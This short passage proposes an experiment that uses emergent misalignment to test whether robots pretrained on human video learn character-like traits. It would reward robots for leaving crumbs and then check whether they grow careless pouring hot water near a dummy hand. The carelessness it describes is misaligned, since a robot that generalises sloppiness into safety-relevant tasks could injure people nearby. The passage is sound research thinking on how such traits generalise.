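Researchers could use emergent misalignment to test whether video teaches a robot anything like a character. They could take two robots with the same language component, one pretrained on human video and the other only on robot data, and reward both for leaving crumbs under the toaster. They could then check whether either had become less careful when pouring hot water near a dummy hand. If only the robot pretrained on human video had, it would probably have learned from people that the two kinds of carelessness go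 together. Engineers might then be able to teach general care by rewarding it in a few safe tasks.
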